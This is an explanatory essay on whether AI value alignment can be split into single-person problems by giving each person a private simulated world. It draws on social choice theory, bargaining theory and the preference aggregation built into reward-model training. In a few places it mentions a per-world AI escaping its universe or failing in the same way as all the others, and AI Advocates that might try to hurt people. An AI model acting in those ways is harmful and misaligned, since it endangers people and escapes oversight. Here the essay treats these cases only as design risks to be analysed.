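# Can the value alignment problem be reduced to a single-agent problem, and what is lost when it is?

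## What problem would separate worlds avoid?

Value alignment is the task of making an AI system act in accordance with the values of those it serves. This is hard even when the AI serves one person, because someone has to find out what that person values and then build a system that acts on it. Serving many people is harder because they want things that cannot all happen, so the designers need a way to turn many people's preferences into one ranking of outcomes, or at least one choice. This step is called aggregation, and economists and philosophers have long studied it as social choice theory.

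One proposal would avoid aggregation by giving each person a separate world, usually simulated, run by an AI aligned with that person alone. This would split the problem of aligning AI with everyone into many single-person problems. Whether that helps depends on why aggregation is hard.

In *Personal Universes*, Yampolskiy (2019), a computer scientist who has argued for the proposal, divides value alignment into three tasks: learning each person's values, combining them in a way acceptable to all, and building a system that acts on the result. Yampolskiy calls the combining "the Hard problem of value alignment", assumes that some method will learn the values, and sets aside how a computer would represent them. These large assumptions also leave out the danger that an AI will fulfil a wish in some perverse way. Even if separate worlds succeeded completely, we would therefore still have to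 learn each person's values and build a system that acts on them.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, ranked the difficulties differently. He put choosing a good goal for a powerful AI only midway in difficulty, and thought the hard part was designing any stable goal that would not wipe out humanity by default. Still, combining people's values is hard even without AI, as an example with three people can show.

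### A vote that goes round in a circle

Suppose Ann, Bob and Cleo share one AI, which can turn an empty valley into a forest, a farm or a town. They rank the options from best to worst:

- Ann: forest, farm, town
- Bob: farm, town, forest
- Cleo: town, forest, farm

The AI puts the options to a vote, two at a time. Ann and Cleo prefer the forest to the farm, so the forest wins by two to one. Ann and Bob prefer the farm to the town, so the farm wins by two to one. Bob and Cleo prefer the town to the forest, so the town wins by two to one, even though the forest beats the farm and the farm beats the town. Whichever option the AI builds, two of the three people would have preferred the same alternative.

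The Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) works through the same pattern with letters for the options. Holding the votes one after another does not help, because whoever sets the order picks the winner. If the AI starts with forest against farm, the forest wins but then loses to the town. Starting with farm against town leads to the forest, and starting with town against forest leads to the farm.

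Each person in the story has a consistent ranking with a clear favourite, so an AI that served only Ann would plant the forest. The circle appears only when someone tries to combine the three rankings, which is most of the appeal of keeping them separate.

### What Arrow proved

Perhaps majority voting is just a bad rule. The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any rule does better. He considered rules that take everybody's ranking of the options and return one ranking for the group, and he set five conditions:

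- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for any combination of rankings that people might turn out to have.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on where they place any others.
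- Nondictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want.

Arrow's theorem is that with three or more options, and at least two people, no rule meets all five.

*Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains* (Le Breton and Weymark, 2002) outlines the proof, which also uses the circle. A group is decisive if society ranks one option above another whenever everyone in the group does. By the weak Pareto condition, the whole population is decisive. Any decisive group of two or more can be split into two parts. Suppose one part has Ann's ranking, the other has Bob's, and everyone outside the group has Cleo's. Both parts prefer the farm to the town, so society must too. If society ranks the forest above the town, it agrees with the Ann part against everyone else. If it does not, then the farm is above the town and the town is at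 least level with the forest, so the farm is above the forest, and society agrees with the Bob part against everyone else. Either way, a smaller group has prevailed over everyone else on one pair of options. A further step, which relies on independence, shows that a group with this power over one pair has it over every pair. Repeating the argument shrinks the decisive group to one person, who is a dictator.

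Yampolskiy cites Arrow to support the view that people's moral preferences probably can't be merged without sacrificing somebody's interests. Somebody loses out whenever two people want incompatible things, which is clear without a theorem. Arrow proved something narrower and less obvious, that no ranking rule can work from people's rankings alone and meet all five of his conditions. Many rules are possible if they can violate one of the conditions or use more information.

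For instance, people's preferences may vary less than the first condition allows. In 1948 Duncan Black proved that majority voting among an odd number of people never goes in a circle if everyone judges the options along a single line, such as the temperature of a shared pot of porridge, and likes an option less the further it is from their favourite point. But it seems unlikely that everything people want from a powerful AI lies along one line. Le Breton and Weymark also note that the theorem does not apply directly when people care only about their own share of private goods, which matters for separate worlds.

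Another option is to give up independence. In a Borda count, each voter gives the most points to their top option and fewer to each one below. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with three voters and four candidates in which B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the one voter who prefers A moves B from second place to last, B drops to 9 points and A wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. This makes the method easy to cheat, and Borda reportedly replied that he meant it for honest people. If an AI could learn everyone's values accurately, as Yampolskiy assumes, lying on the ballot would be pointless and a main objection to the Borda count would no longer apply, which would slightly weaken the case for private worlds.

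Rules can also take into account how strongly people want things. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that, if Arrow's other conditions stay, this doesn't escape the impossibility unless those strengths can be compared between people, such as Ann's wish for a forest against Bob's wish for a farm. Arrow thought such comparisons made no sense. Grades such as "good" or "poor" are a milder version of the same idea. Ranking options by their median grade meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades, but only if people mean roughly the same thing by "good".

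So aggregation is possible, at a price, and people can disagree about which price to pay just as they disagree about forests and farms.

### Pareto optimality, extrapolated volition and bargaining

An outcome is Pareto optimal when nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Almost everyone accepts this as a minimum requirement, because if an outcome fails it, someone could be made better off without harming anyone else. But it does little to settle conflicts. In the valley, all three options are Pareto optimal, since each is somebody's favourite and any change would leave that person worse off. An AI that gave one person everything they wanted and ignored everyone else could also produce a Pareto optimal outcome.

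Another hope is that people disagree less than they seem to, because some of what they ask for rests on mistakes. Yudkowsky imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. In a clear sense, Fred wants box B. Similarly, a person's extrapolated volition is what that person would want if better informed and more reflective. Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on humanity's extrapolated volition, where people's extrapolated wishes agree. But this still requires combining different people's preferences. A weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might give way to a strong, clear one held by 10%, so somebody has to compare how strong different people's preferences are, as in Sen's escape from Arrow. Yudkowsky also warned against extrapolating the person you would become by making your decisions "alone in a padded cell", since people's values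 grow through contact with others, and anyone who plans to extrapolate each person separately has to deal with that problem.

Bargaining theory treats aggregation as a deal between parties who can agree on any of a range of outcomes. If they fail to agree, each gets a fixed fallback, called the disagreement point. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, derived from a few general assumptions the rule that the parties should choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms leads to a different unique answer. Under their rule, each party gets the same fraction of the most it could gain, and that fraction is as large as the options allow.

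Suppose Ann and Bob have 12 hours of an AI's time to share. Each hour is worth one unit to whoever gets it, but Bob can use at most 6. If they fail to agree, neither gets anything. Nash's rule picks the split with the largest product of gains, so each gets 6 hours, because 6 × 6 = 36 is more than 7 × 5 = 35 or 8 × 4 = 32. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives both people the same fraction of their best case. Ann's best case is 12 hours and Bob's is 6, so Ann gets 8 and Bob gets 4, which is two-thirds for each.

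Bob's limit affects the two rules' results differently. If Bob could use all 12 hours, both rules would give 6 and 6. The limit only removes splits that Nash's rule would not have chosen anyway, so it does not change that rule's result. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the limit halves Bob's best case, so Bob's share falls. It is not obvious which result is fairer.

Neither rule requires comparing Ann's units with Bob's. Measuring Ann's gains on a scale ten times as large would not change how the hours are divided. Both rules avoid the comparison by letting a third outcome, the disagreement point, affect the choice between any two others, a kind of dependence that Arrow's independence condition forbids. The drawback is that the division depends heavily on the disagreement point, so a person who can do well without a deal gets more from the deal. If Ann would keep 4 of the hours even if the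 talks failed, while Bob would still get none, Nash's rule would now give Ann 8 and Bob 4, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would give them about 8.6 and 3.4.

### Training already combines preferences

Developers of language models already aggregate people's preferences, whether or not they think of it that way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses. Developers fit a "reward model" that predicts which response people prefer, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Because the reward model gives each response a single score, fitting it means settling people's disagreements somehow.

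*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys how the standard alignment method combines people's preferences. In an idealised case, where the data are complete and each response's score can vary freely, the method ranks responses exactly by their Borda score, which is the chance that a random person prefers the response to a random alternative. Some developers first replace the split votes on each pair of responses with the majority's answer. The method then becomes the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority votes they win against other responses.

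This can change the winner. Suppose 55% of people rank three responses X, Y, Z and the other 45% rank them Y, Z, X. X wins both of its contests by 55 to 45, so it comes first under the Copeland rule. Its Borda score, with the other two responses weighted equally, is 0.55. Y loses narrowly to X, but everyone prefers it to Z, so it scores 0.725 and comes first under Borda. A step that looks like cleaning up noisy data can therefore determine whether the winner is a narrow majority's favorite or a broad compromise.

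Halpern and colleagues point out that the circle also appears here, even when every person giving feedback is consistent. With the valley rankings above, all three options would have a Borda score of one half. The reward model would score them equally, and further training would leave the language model choosing among them in the same proportions as before. The reward model can also score one response higher than another even when every person prefers the other. This can happen because, in practice, one set of parameters produces all the scores, and fitting the remaining comparisons can shift those parameters in favor of the response nobody prefers.

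In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) find the same pattern beyond language models, in learned auctions and in ranking systems trained on clicks. In these systems, the training loss acts as an implicit voting rule.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) make the most general version of the point in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They argue that aligning an AI becomes a social choice problem whenever its decisions affect more than one person. They assume that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of fixed features of the options, which is a real restriction, and that the mix of questions is the same in training and in use. Under these assumptions, they prove that a model trained on pooled feedback has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as a lottery that, for each question, picks one of the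 people who gave feedback at random and does what that person would choose. This does not contradict the Borda result, which concerns the order of the scores and not the average effect of the model's choices.

A lottery takes no account of how much each person has at stake, so a small group with a very strong preference can lose again and again to a majority that hardly cares. Wojtowicz and colleagues also fitted preferences for 2,387 people who had compared language-model responses. Pooled training and maximising total welfare each left some of them worse off than a model that picked at random. Guaranteeing each person a minimum level of welfare protected them but lowered the average, and somebody has to decide how high that minimum should be.

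Their condition, that the decisions affect more than one person, might also offer a way to avoid the problem. If an AI's decisions affected only Ann, there would be no second ranking to combine with hers, and no need for a voting rule, a floor or a disagreement point. Designers might avoid combining rankings altogether if they could arrange for each AI's decisions to affect only one person.

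## What has been proposed?

Yampolskiy's *Personal Universes* proposes giving each person a separate world, which a superintelligent AI would keep adjusting to fit that person's values. He calls each world an "individual simulated universe". "Private world" is a better general name, since the worlds in some versions of the idea might not be simulations. The person a private world serves is its owner.

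### Life in a private world

The AI would aim at the owner's extrapolated volition, which applies Yudkowsky's idea to one person at a time. The resulting world could be almost anything. An owner could live as a king, a slave or a villain, and the world could be unfair or painful if the owner truly wanted that. A villain would have no victims if the other inhabitants are, as Yampolskiy describes them, non-playing characters or philosophical zombies (beings that act just like conscious people but experience nothing).

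The simulation would have to be very convincing. Yampolskiy proposes a "Universal Turing Test", in which a person tries to work out whether their surroundings are synthetic, and the technology is ready once people consistently can't tell. As evidence that simulations might become this convincing, he cites progress in virtual reality and the popularity of online worlds such as Second Life and Ultima Online. But people visited those worlds largely to meet other real people, so their popularity is weak evidence of how many of us would want a universe to ourselves.

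An owner could enter the simulation in two ways. In the biological version, the owner's body stays in the physical world, where robots look after it while the owner experiences the simulation. In the uploaded version, a software copy of the owner's mind lives inside the simulation. An uploaded mind is easier to back up, modify or reset to an earlier memory, but a biological owner has a better claim to be the same person who entered. Uploading would also let copies of one person, taken at different ages, each have their own world. Ann at 20 and Ann at 60 would then be two owners, which could matter a lot when owners have to share computing power.

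In both versions, Yampolskiy thinks it is probably best if owners forget that they are in a simulation. He wants to spare them solipsism syndrome, the feeling that nothing outside one's own mind is real. He also wants owners to have several options that seem to depend on remembering:

- An "undo button" would reverse actions or experiences that the owner regrets.
- Owners could visit other people's universes, perhaps as different characters, and pick up new values there. Their own worlds would then adapt.
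- Two or more people could live in one universe if they accepted a set of values that satisfied them all. Each would get a world that fitted them less well, so each would have a "divorce" option.

It's hard to see how Ann could ask for a divorce if she has forgotten that there is anywhere else to go. Her AI could watch for signs that she would want to leave if she remembered, and then restore her memory, but her right to leave would depend on the AI's judgement. Yampolskiy does not say how he would deal with this.

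The visits partly address Yudkowsky's worry about extrapolating a person in isolation, because owners' values could still grow through contact with others. The shared universes bring back aggregation on a small scale. If Ann, Bob and Cleo moved in together, they would again have to settle what to do with the valley. But each of them could go home, much as people can leave any community in the "framework for utopia" that the philosopher Robert Nozick described in 1974.

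### Benefits and weaknesses

The most obvious benefit is that owners never have to compromise, even on small details. Yampolskiy adds that the system should be easier to design and safeguard because it is less complex overall. This seems right for each individual AI, since it has only one person to satisfy. It is less clear for the whole system, which would contain billions of these AIs and a base layer of physical machinery, resource allocation and enforcement that all the private worlds depend on. Yampolskiy quotes the AI commentator Daniel Faggella, who imagines a "Singleton", a single power that rules the physical world and keeps everyone's computers safe. Such an agent might be simpler than an AI that tried to give everyone a good life in one shared world, but somebody would still have to decide what it should do, and everyone would depend on that decision.

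Yampolskiy's third benefit is that if Ann's AI goes badly wrong, it ruins only her universe. That would be an advantage over a single AI in charge of everything, but only if Ann's AI cannot escape her universe and the AIs don't all fail in the same way. If every universe ran on the same software, one mistake in how that software learned people's values could ruin all the universes. A failure in the base layer would also affect everyone.

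Yampolskiy concedes several weaknesses. People with extreme preferences might want to stop others from living as they choose and try to sabotage other universes or the base layer. He expects the base layer to be easier to secure once most people and their complicated preferences have moved out of physical reality, but he leaves the security of the computers to future work. He also lists as unsolved the superintelligence that hands out resources as the "operating system" of physical reality, and the psychological effects of living in a "fake" world.

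Someone would also need a way to tell how well a universe serves its owner. Yampolskiy suggests asking owners while they are inside the simulation, asking them again while they watch a recording from outside, letting them try other universes first, or having other conscious beings review the result. He admits that such measures are hard to design and easy to abuse.

In the early stages, before the AI understands its owner well, people might have to spell out their wishes precisely. Yampolskiy reproduces an attempt by the Open-Source Wish Project to word a safe wish for immortality. Under this wording, the wisher's injuries must heal three standard deviations faster than average, no illness may disable them for more than fifteen days in a year, and saying a set phrase five times resets their age. Yampolskiy says even this is far from foolproof. Since one familiar wish takes this much care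 to word, nobody is going to specify a whole universe this way, so the proposal depends heavily on its assumption that AI can learn what people value.

Yampolskiy (2022), in *Metaverse*, republished the proposal as a journal article with a nearly identical abstract. He does not seem to expect anyone to get as far as building it. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Fridman introduces him as believing that artificial general intelligence is almost 100% likely to destroy human civilisation eventually. When the host of another podcast, The Great Simplification (2026), asked what we would do if everyone agreed with him, Yampolskiy answered, "We would not build general superintelligence." He would rely on narrow systems that solve particular problems. The proposal's best-known advocate would therefore rather not build the technology it needs, though this doesn't contradict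 the proposal, which says what to do with a superintelligence that can already learn and serve a person's values.

### Would everyone be better off?

Yampolskiy claims that private worlds are "strictly superior" for everyone except those who value worse alignment for other people. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cleo share a farm, and then each gets a private valley. Ann gets her forest and moves from her second choice to her first, while Cleo gets her town and moves from her last choice to her first. Bob already had his farm, so he is no better off. "Strictly" is therefore too strong whenever the shared world suits somebody perfectly, but this is a small problem, because a real shared world has so many details that almost everybody must be compromising on something.

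A bigger problem is that the example treats each person as caring only about the scenery. Suppose Cleo wants a town because she wants to live among other people, particularly Ann and Bob. She wishes them well, so Yampolskiy's exception doesn't cover her. A private town full of convincing characters still wouldn't give her what she wants, and she would be better off in a real town with her friends. She could invite them to share a universe, but they might prefer their own.

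It is also unclear whom the exception covers. Suppose Ann thinks it is wrong to hunt even simulated animals, and Bob wants to hunt in his universe. Ann does not object to Bob's AI serving him well in general, but satisfying her wish would make it serve him worse. If the exception covers only people who want others to be badly served for its own sake, Ann falls outside it, and the claim is false for her. If it covers everyone whose wishes conflict with someone else's, the claim is easier to defend, but it no longer applies to people with firm moral views about how others should live, which probably includes most of us.

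The claim is closer to the truth for people who care only about their own experiences and don't mind where they come from, so I would not read it as a general result about what people want.

### A lower bound on a good future

In a 2021 online discussion, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy used private worlds differently, as a lower bound on how good the outcome would be. Kosoy argued that if somebody found a reasonable way to combine people's values, the result should be at least as good as a private utopia for every person, as isolated from the others as that person wanted. Kosoy stressed that this was "not necessarily the true optimum".

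Yampolskiy wants private worlds so that we can skip aggregation, whereas Kosoy assumes that we will aggregate and uses private worlds to judge how well we did it. Kosoy pictured everyone bargaining, with everyone's death as the disagreement point because a badly built AI might cause it. Kosoy thought the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would probably secure the lower bound in most cases. Nash's rule seemed riskier for notorious people whom millions of others would like to hurt, and Kosoy suggested a formal operator that would discount such wishes in a first round of bargaining.

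In Kosoy's private utopias, the AI could also create conscious beings. Nobody could simulate an existing person without that person's consent, but a utopia's owner could have a population of low-status people to lord over. Kosoy agreed that this might be bad but still preferred it to human extinction.

One reason to want such a population is that some of the things people want are scarce by nature. Kosoy tentatively described a personal utopia as a place where many interesting things happen, some of them bad within limits, and where Kosoy has high status and plays an especially important part in events. Not everyone can have the leading role in a single world, but each person can have it in a separate world, as long as someone or something else plays the supporting parts.

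Another participant in the discussion objected that the lower bound might be very low. To a utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, it could lie about midway between extinction and a true utopia on a logarithmic scale. If extinction scores 1 and the best possible future scores a trillion, that midpoint is a million, or a millionth of the best possible score. Kosoy replied that hardly anyone is a utilitarian. That may be so, but then even the claim that private worlds are good enough depends on whose values we use to judge them.

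### ELYSIUM

*The ELYSIUM Proposal* (2024), by Roko, a pseudonymous writer on AI, returned to the idea of private worlds and added some rules. ELYSIUM stands for "Extrapolated voLitions Yielding Separate Individualized Utopias for Mankind". Each person would have an AI Advocate to represent their interests, and people could pool their resources. Yampolskiy's universes are all simulations, but Roko seemed less sure that this was necessary. Roko answered "Well. Maybe." when a commenter argued that virtual worlds are strictly better because nobody wants a utopia limited by the laws of physics.

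The baseline rules would apply in every private world. One would forbid unwanted torture, "even if the torturer enjoys it", and others would stop people from using their utopias as weapons. Created minds would have to consent enthusiastically to being created. Roko suggested that humans need not write all the rules themselves, since an AI-assisted negotiation could produce them when the system starts. Thomas Cederborg argued in the comments that no such rules would protect people from clever Advocates that tried to hurt them.

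Roko hoped separation would turn most human conflict into a much easier negotiation over how much money or general-purpose resources each person gets, but admitted that the remaining parts "could get messy". In the valley, Ann, Bob and Cleo would argue about acres instead of forests and farms. This could well be progress, because acres are easy to divide. ELYSIUM would leave less to aggregate, but the three would still need some way to agree on the division and on the baseline rules, which nobody can choose for themselves alone.

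### The reduction as an argument

What would have to be true for separate worlds to get rid of aggregation completely? Call the splitting of alignment into many single-person problems the reduction. The case for it goes roughly like this:

1. An AI can learn what each owner values and act on it.
2. Each private world affects only its owner, and nobody else cares what happens in it.
3. There are enough resources for every owner, so that no one's world comes at the expense of another's.
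4. Each private world has only one agent in it, the owner, so nobody else's interests count there.
5. Everything of value to the owner can be supplied inside the private world.
6. So, by 1 to 4, AIs can serve everyone without anyone having to combine different people's preferences.
7. So, by 5 and 6, the reduction works and costs nobody anything of value.

Almost any plan for aligning AI depends on the first premise, so doubts about it are not a special reason to prefer a shared world. They matter more here in one respect, because an owner who has forgotten the outside world has fewer ways to notice that the AI has misunderstood them.

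To support the third premise, Yampolskiy cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that our galactic supercluster has enough energy for trillions of simulated universes. Even one trillion would give each person now alive more than a hundred. This shows that everyone could have a universe, but the premise requires that everyone have enough. If Ann can always use more computing power, she could have used whatever Bob gets.

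The three proposals differ most over the fourth premise. It holds in Yampolskiy's universes if the other characters really are zombies, but not in any world with the created minds that Kosoy and Roko allow. Roko's consent rule makes sense only because those minds have interests of their own.

If the second, third or fourth premise fails, somebody has to weigh one person's preferences against another's, so the reduction no longer avoids aggregation. If only the fifth fails, the reduction still avoids aggregation, but Cleo spends her life in a town without her friends.

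## When do separate worlds make aggregation unnecessary?

The argument for the reduction assumes that nobody cares about anyone else's private world and that there are enough resources for every owner. A small model shows what each assumption contributes.

### A list of worlds

In this model, an outcome is a list of worlds (x1, x2, ..., xn), with one entry for each of n people. The model makes two assumptions:

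- Each person ranks outcomes only by their own entry. Economists call such preferences selfish, although someone who has them need not be unkind, only indifferent to what other people's worlds contain.
- Every combination is feasible. Whatever world one person gets, the AIs can still build any world for anyone else.

Suppose each person also has a favourite world, and let F be the list of these favourites. By the second assumption, the AIs can build F. Each person judges an outcome only by their own world in it, and they like no world more than their favourite, so everyone likes F at least as much as any other outcome.

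The Pareto principle is then enough to select F. If Y gives even one person something worse than their favourite, switching from Y to F helps that person and hurts nobody, so Y is not Pareto optimal. Some people may have several equal favourites, but then nobody minds which one they get.

For example, suppose Ann wants a quiet world and a newcomer, Ben, wants a lively one. If they share a world, it can be quiet or lively, and both options are Pareto optimal. If they have a world each, there are four possible outcomes, listed here with Ann's world first: (quiet, quiet), (quiet, lively), (lively, quiet) and (lively, lively). Ann is happiest with either of the first two and Ben with either the second or the fourth, so (quiet, lively) is best for both. Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would both pick it. So would letting Ann decide everything and Ben break her ties, or the other way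 round. The designers therefore don't have to argue about which of these rules is fairest.

The proof relies on the ethical assumption that the AI should help Ben whenever this leaves Ann no worse off. Hardly anyone would reject this, but it is stronger than Arrow's weak Pareto condition, which applies only when everyone strictly prefers one option. Ann is indifferent between (quiet, quiet) and (quiet, lively), so weak Pareto alone would allow the AI to give Ben a quiet world.

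### Dividing 100 units

Worlds use resources, so some combinations of worlds may be impossible, but the proof only needs the combination of everyone's favourites to be feasible. Suppose the base layer can supply 100 units of computing power, and Ann and Ben each want as much as they can use, which is 40 units. Both can then have everything they want, with 20 units left over. The AI could not give them 60 each, but neither of them wants 60.

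If each can use 70, they want 140 units between them. Giving either of them fewer than 30 would waste units, since the other can't use more than 70. But every split of the 100 units that gives Ann between 30 and 70 is Pareto optimal, because any further unit for her is one that Ben would have used. Ann likes 70–30 best and Ben likes 30–70 best. Choosing among these splits is a distributive decision, because somebody has to weigh Ann's gain against Ben's loss, even though neither of them cares what the other does with the units.

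The dispute shrinks as the shortage does, so having nearly enough for everyone still helps a lot. If each person can use k units, where k is between 50 and 100, Ann's share can be anything from 100 − k to k. That leaves 40 units in dispute when k is 70, 10 when k is 55 and none when k is 50.

Now suppose Cleo joins them and can also use 70 units. Consider three ways of dividing the 100 units between Ann, Ben and Cleo, in that order:

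- 60, 40, 0
- 0, 60, 40
- 40, 0, 60

Ben and Cleo prefer the second division to the first. Ann and Cleo prefer the third to the second. Ann and Ben prefer the first to the third. Majority voting produces a cycle, as it did in the valley, although this time all three care only about their own share.

### Arrow's theorem with private goods

Selfishness limits how people can rank outcomes. Ann, for instance, would never rank (quiet, lively) above (quiet, quiet). One might therefore hope that selfish preferences offer a way around Arrow's theorem, as preferences along a single line do.

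Proving Arrow's theorem for private goods required a different argument from the original proof. Arrow had believed that the private-goods version followed immediately from the original theorem. Le Breton and Weymark trace this belief to an error in how he first stated the theorem in 1951, which Blau discovered in 1957.

Dividing the 100 units is too simple a problem for Arrow's theorem to apply. Bordes, Hammond and Le Breton (2004) point out in *Social Welfare Functionals on Restricted Domains and in Economic Environments* that "pure cake division" allows only one set of preferences, because everyone wants more cake. Arrow's independence condition limits how a rule may respond when people's rankings change, so it has no effect if the rankings can't change. An AI could rank divisions by the size of the smallest share, which would also meet Arrow's other conditions, but it would still be making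 a distributive decision.

Matters change once there are two goods, such as memory and processing power, because people can then differ over which they would rather have. Kalai, Muller and Satterthwaite (1979), in *Social welfare functions when preferences are convex, strictly monotonic, and continuous*, developed the method of proof for public goods, where everyone gets the same bundle. Bordes and Le Breton (1989), in *Arrovian theorems with private alternatives domains and selfish individuals*, then adapted it to private goods. In the standard economic case, their theorem has these conditions:

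- There are at least two divisible goods, and an outcome gives each person some amount of each.
- Every combination of individual bundles counts as an outcome, except that nobody's bundle may be completely empty.
- Each person cares only about their own bundle and always prefers more of a good to less.
- Preferences are continuous, so tiny changes in a bundle never cause sudden jumps, and convex, so a mixture of two equally good bundles is never worse than either.
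- The rule must produce a ranking for every set of preferences of this kind.

Under these conditions, any rule that satisfies weak Pareto and independence has a dictator.

The proof starts with sets of three outcomes. Suppose Ann might get 10 units of memory and 1 of processing power, or 4 of each, or 1 of memory and 10 of processing power. Depending on what her world needs, she could rank these three bundles in any order. If everyone could rank their own bundles in three outcomes in any order, the outcomes form a "free triple". Because rankings of a free triple are unrestricted, Arrow's original theorem applies to it, and somebody is a dictator over those three outcomes.

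If two free triples share two outcomes, they must have the same dictator, since two different dictators could demand opposite rankings of the shared pair. A chain of overlapping triples therefore extends one person's power from one pair of outcomes to another.

Each link must be a free triple for everyone at once, which is difficult with private goods because Ann's chain of bundles may be shorter than Ben's. Bordes and Le Breton dealt with this by adding loops of three or four steps that lead from a pair of bundles back to the same pair, lengthening a chain without changing where it ends. With enough loops, everyone's chain has the same length, and the separate chains combine into one chain of whole outcomes. One person therefore dictates over every pair of outcomes that each person could rank either way.

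This leaves the pairs on which somebody's ranking is fixed, for example because one outcome gives Ann more of both goods. Suppose Ben is the dictator found so far, and he prefers outcome X to outcome Y. The proof uses a third outcome, Z, that everyone could rank either way against both X and Y, and a case where Ben ranks Z between them. Because Ben is a dictator over the pairs that include Z, the social ranking puts X above Z and Z above Y, and so X above Y. By independence, it must also put X above Y in the original case, because nobody's ranking of those two has changed. Ben is therefore a dictator over every pair of outcomes.

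The ban on empty bundles matters because nothing fits between an empty bundle and a slightly fuller one in this way. In 1983, the economist Kim Border used this gap to construct a rule for two people that meets Arrow's conditions without a dictator. It ranks outcomes where both people have something first, then those where only Ann does, then those where only Ben does, and last the outcome where neither does. Among outcomes where both have something, the rule follows Ben's preferences, and among those where only one person does, it follows that person's.

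Ben is not strictly a dictator, because the rule ranks leaving him with nothing above leaving Ann with nothing. But his preferences decide the ranking whenever both of them have something. The rule also gives no best way to divide a fixed stock. Moving a little more from Ann to Ben always counts as an improvement as long as she keeps something, but taking everything from her does not, so there is always a better division. Le Breton and Weymark reasonably conclude that private goods offer no satisfactory escape of this kind.

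Agreement about what makes a good world does not help much either. Redekop proved in 1993 that the aggregation rule still has a dictator when everyone has identical tastes for their own goods, provided the rule must work for a wide enough range of shared tastes. Ann and Ben may both prefer memory to processing power, but they still disagree about who should get the memory.

As with Arrow's original theorem, more rules are possible if we can compare how much different people gain. Bordes and colleagues extend several results about rules that use such comparisons to private goods. These rules could accept a loss to Ann for a larger gain to Ben, but separate worlds were supposed to make that kind of judgement unnecessary.

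### Why the theorem doesn't contradict the model

Bordes and Le Breton's theorem and the model of separate worlds both allow every combination. The theorem applies to the model if each person has at least four possible worlds and could rank them in any order. Every rule that ranks all the outcomes and satisfies weak Pareto and independence then has a dictator. This does not contradict the model, because the AI can still give everyone their favourite world.

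This is because a complete ranking includes many comparisons that the AI never needs to make. One example is whether it is better for Ann to get her favourite world and Ben his second choice, or the other way round. By the theorem, one person's preferences always decide comparisons like this. But if Ann and Ben can both have their favourites, the AI doesn't need to make the comparison.

When resources are limited, the AI can't avoid such questions. Arrow's theorem still holds in an important case, the division of a fixed stock of goods among selfish people, as Bordes, Campbell and Le Breton (1995) proved in *Arrow's Theorem for Economic Domains and Edgeworth Hyperboxes*. In the version that Le Breton and Weymark present, there are at least two goods, the division uses up the whole stock, and everyone gets some of each good.

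The case of two people sharing a fixed stock needs a special proof because it has no free triples, meaning sets of three divisions that both people could rank in any order. If Ann can rank three divisions in any order, there is always one that Ben cannot rank last, because he gets whatever she doesn't. The proof therefore uses triples that are free for only one person at a time, and it still shows that there must be a dictator.

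Suppose an AI has four ready-made worlds to give to four people, one each, and people care only about which world they get. If they could rank the worlds in any order, Arrow's conditions again require a dictator. The same is true for any larger number of people with an equal number of worlds. With three people and three worlds, a rule without a dictator exists, but it isn't attractive. It sorts the six possible assignments into two groups of three, ranks one group above the other, and lets one person rank the assignments in the first group and another person rank those in the second.

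### Choosing without ranking

An AI that hands out resources only has to choose a feasible option, not produce a complete ranking. Le Breton and Weymark find that the results for choice rules are more mixed than those for rankings.

Two of Arrow's conditions take a new form here. The first requires consistency, meaning that if the set of options shrinks but some of the chosen options remain, the rule must choose exactly those. The second allows the choice to depend only on people's preferences among feasible options. The rule must also choose only Pareto optimal outcomes and have no dictator.

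An equal-split market can satisfy all of this when the task is to divide a fixed stock. Everyone starts with the same amount of each good, then trades at prices that balance supply and demand. Suppose there are 100 units of memory and 100 of processing power, so Ann and Ben each start with 50 units of both. Ann always spends three-quarters of her budget on memory, for a vast and detailed wilderness, while Ben spends three-quarters of his on processing power, for crowds. The two goods end up at the same price, and Ann trades 25 units of processing power for 25 units of Ben's memory. She then has 75 units of memory and 25 of processing power, and Ben has the reverse. Neither can be worse off than under the equal split, since either could have refused to trade.

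Donaldson and Weymark proposed this example in 1988. Le Breton and Weymark's version adds the assumption that everyone prefers a bundle with some of every good to any bundle that lacks one. With this assumption, the market meets all the conditions and also treats people alike, meaning that if two people's tastes are swapped, what they get is swapped too.

It succeeds partly because the consistency condition never applies. A Pareto optimal division uses up the whole stock, so if the stock shrinks, none of the old choices is still possible and the new choice has nothing to be consistent with. More importantly for separate worlds, the equal split is itself a distributive decision. If Ann started with 60 units of each good and Ben with 40, the market would meet every condition except treating people alike. So some rules for choosing are good, but designers who adopt one have still decided how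 to weigh people's claims.

The results are less encouraging when the AI can also decide what to produce. Arrow's conditions for choice rules can still be satisfied together, but under the known example of such a rule, one of two people dictates. Which one depends on whether everybody's preferences among nearly empty bundles match a fixed pattern. Le Breton and Weymark leave open whether any rule that treats people alike could satisfy the conditions.

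Preferences among nearly empty bundles seem irrelevant, since no Pareto optimal outcome involves them. But the impossibility returns if we require the choice to depend only on preferences among Pareto optimal outcomes and allow a wide enough variety of feasible sets. Duggan and Le Breton have argued that this requirement is too strict. In an example with public goods, it rules out a method that guarantees each person at least what they could have had with an equal share of the resources.

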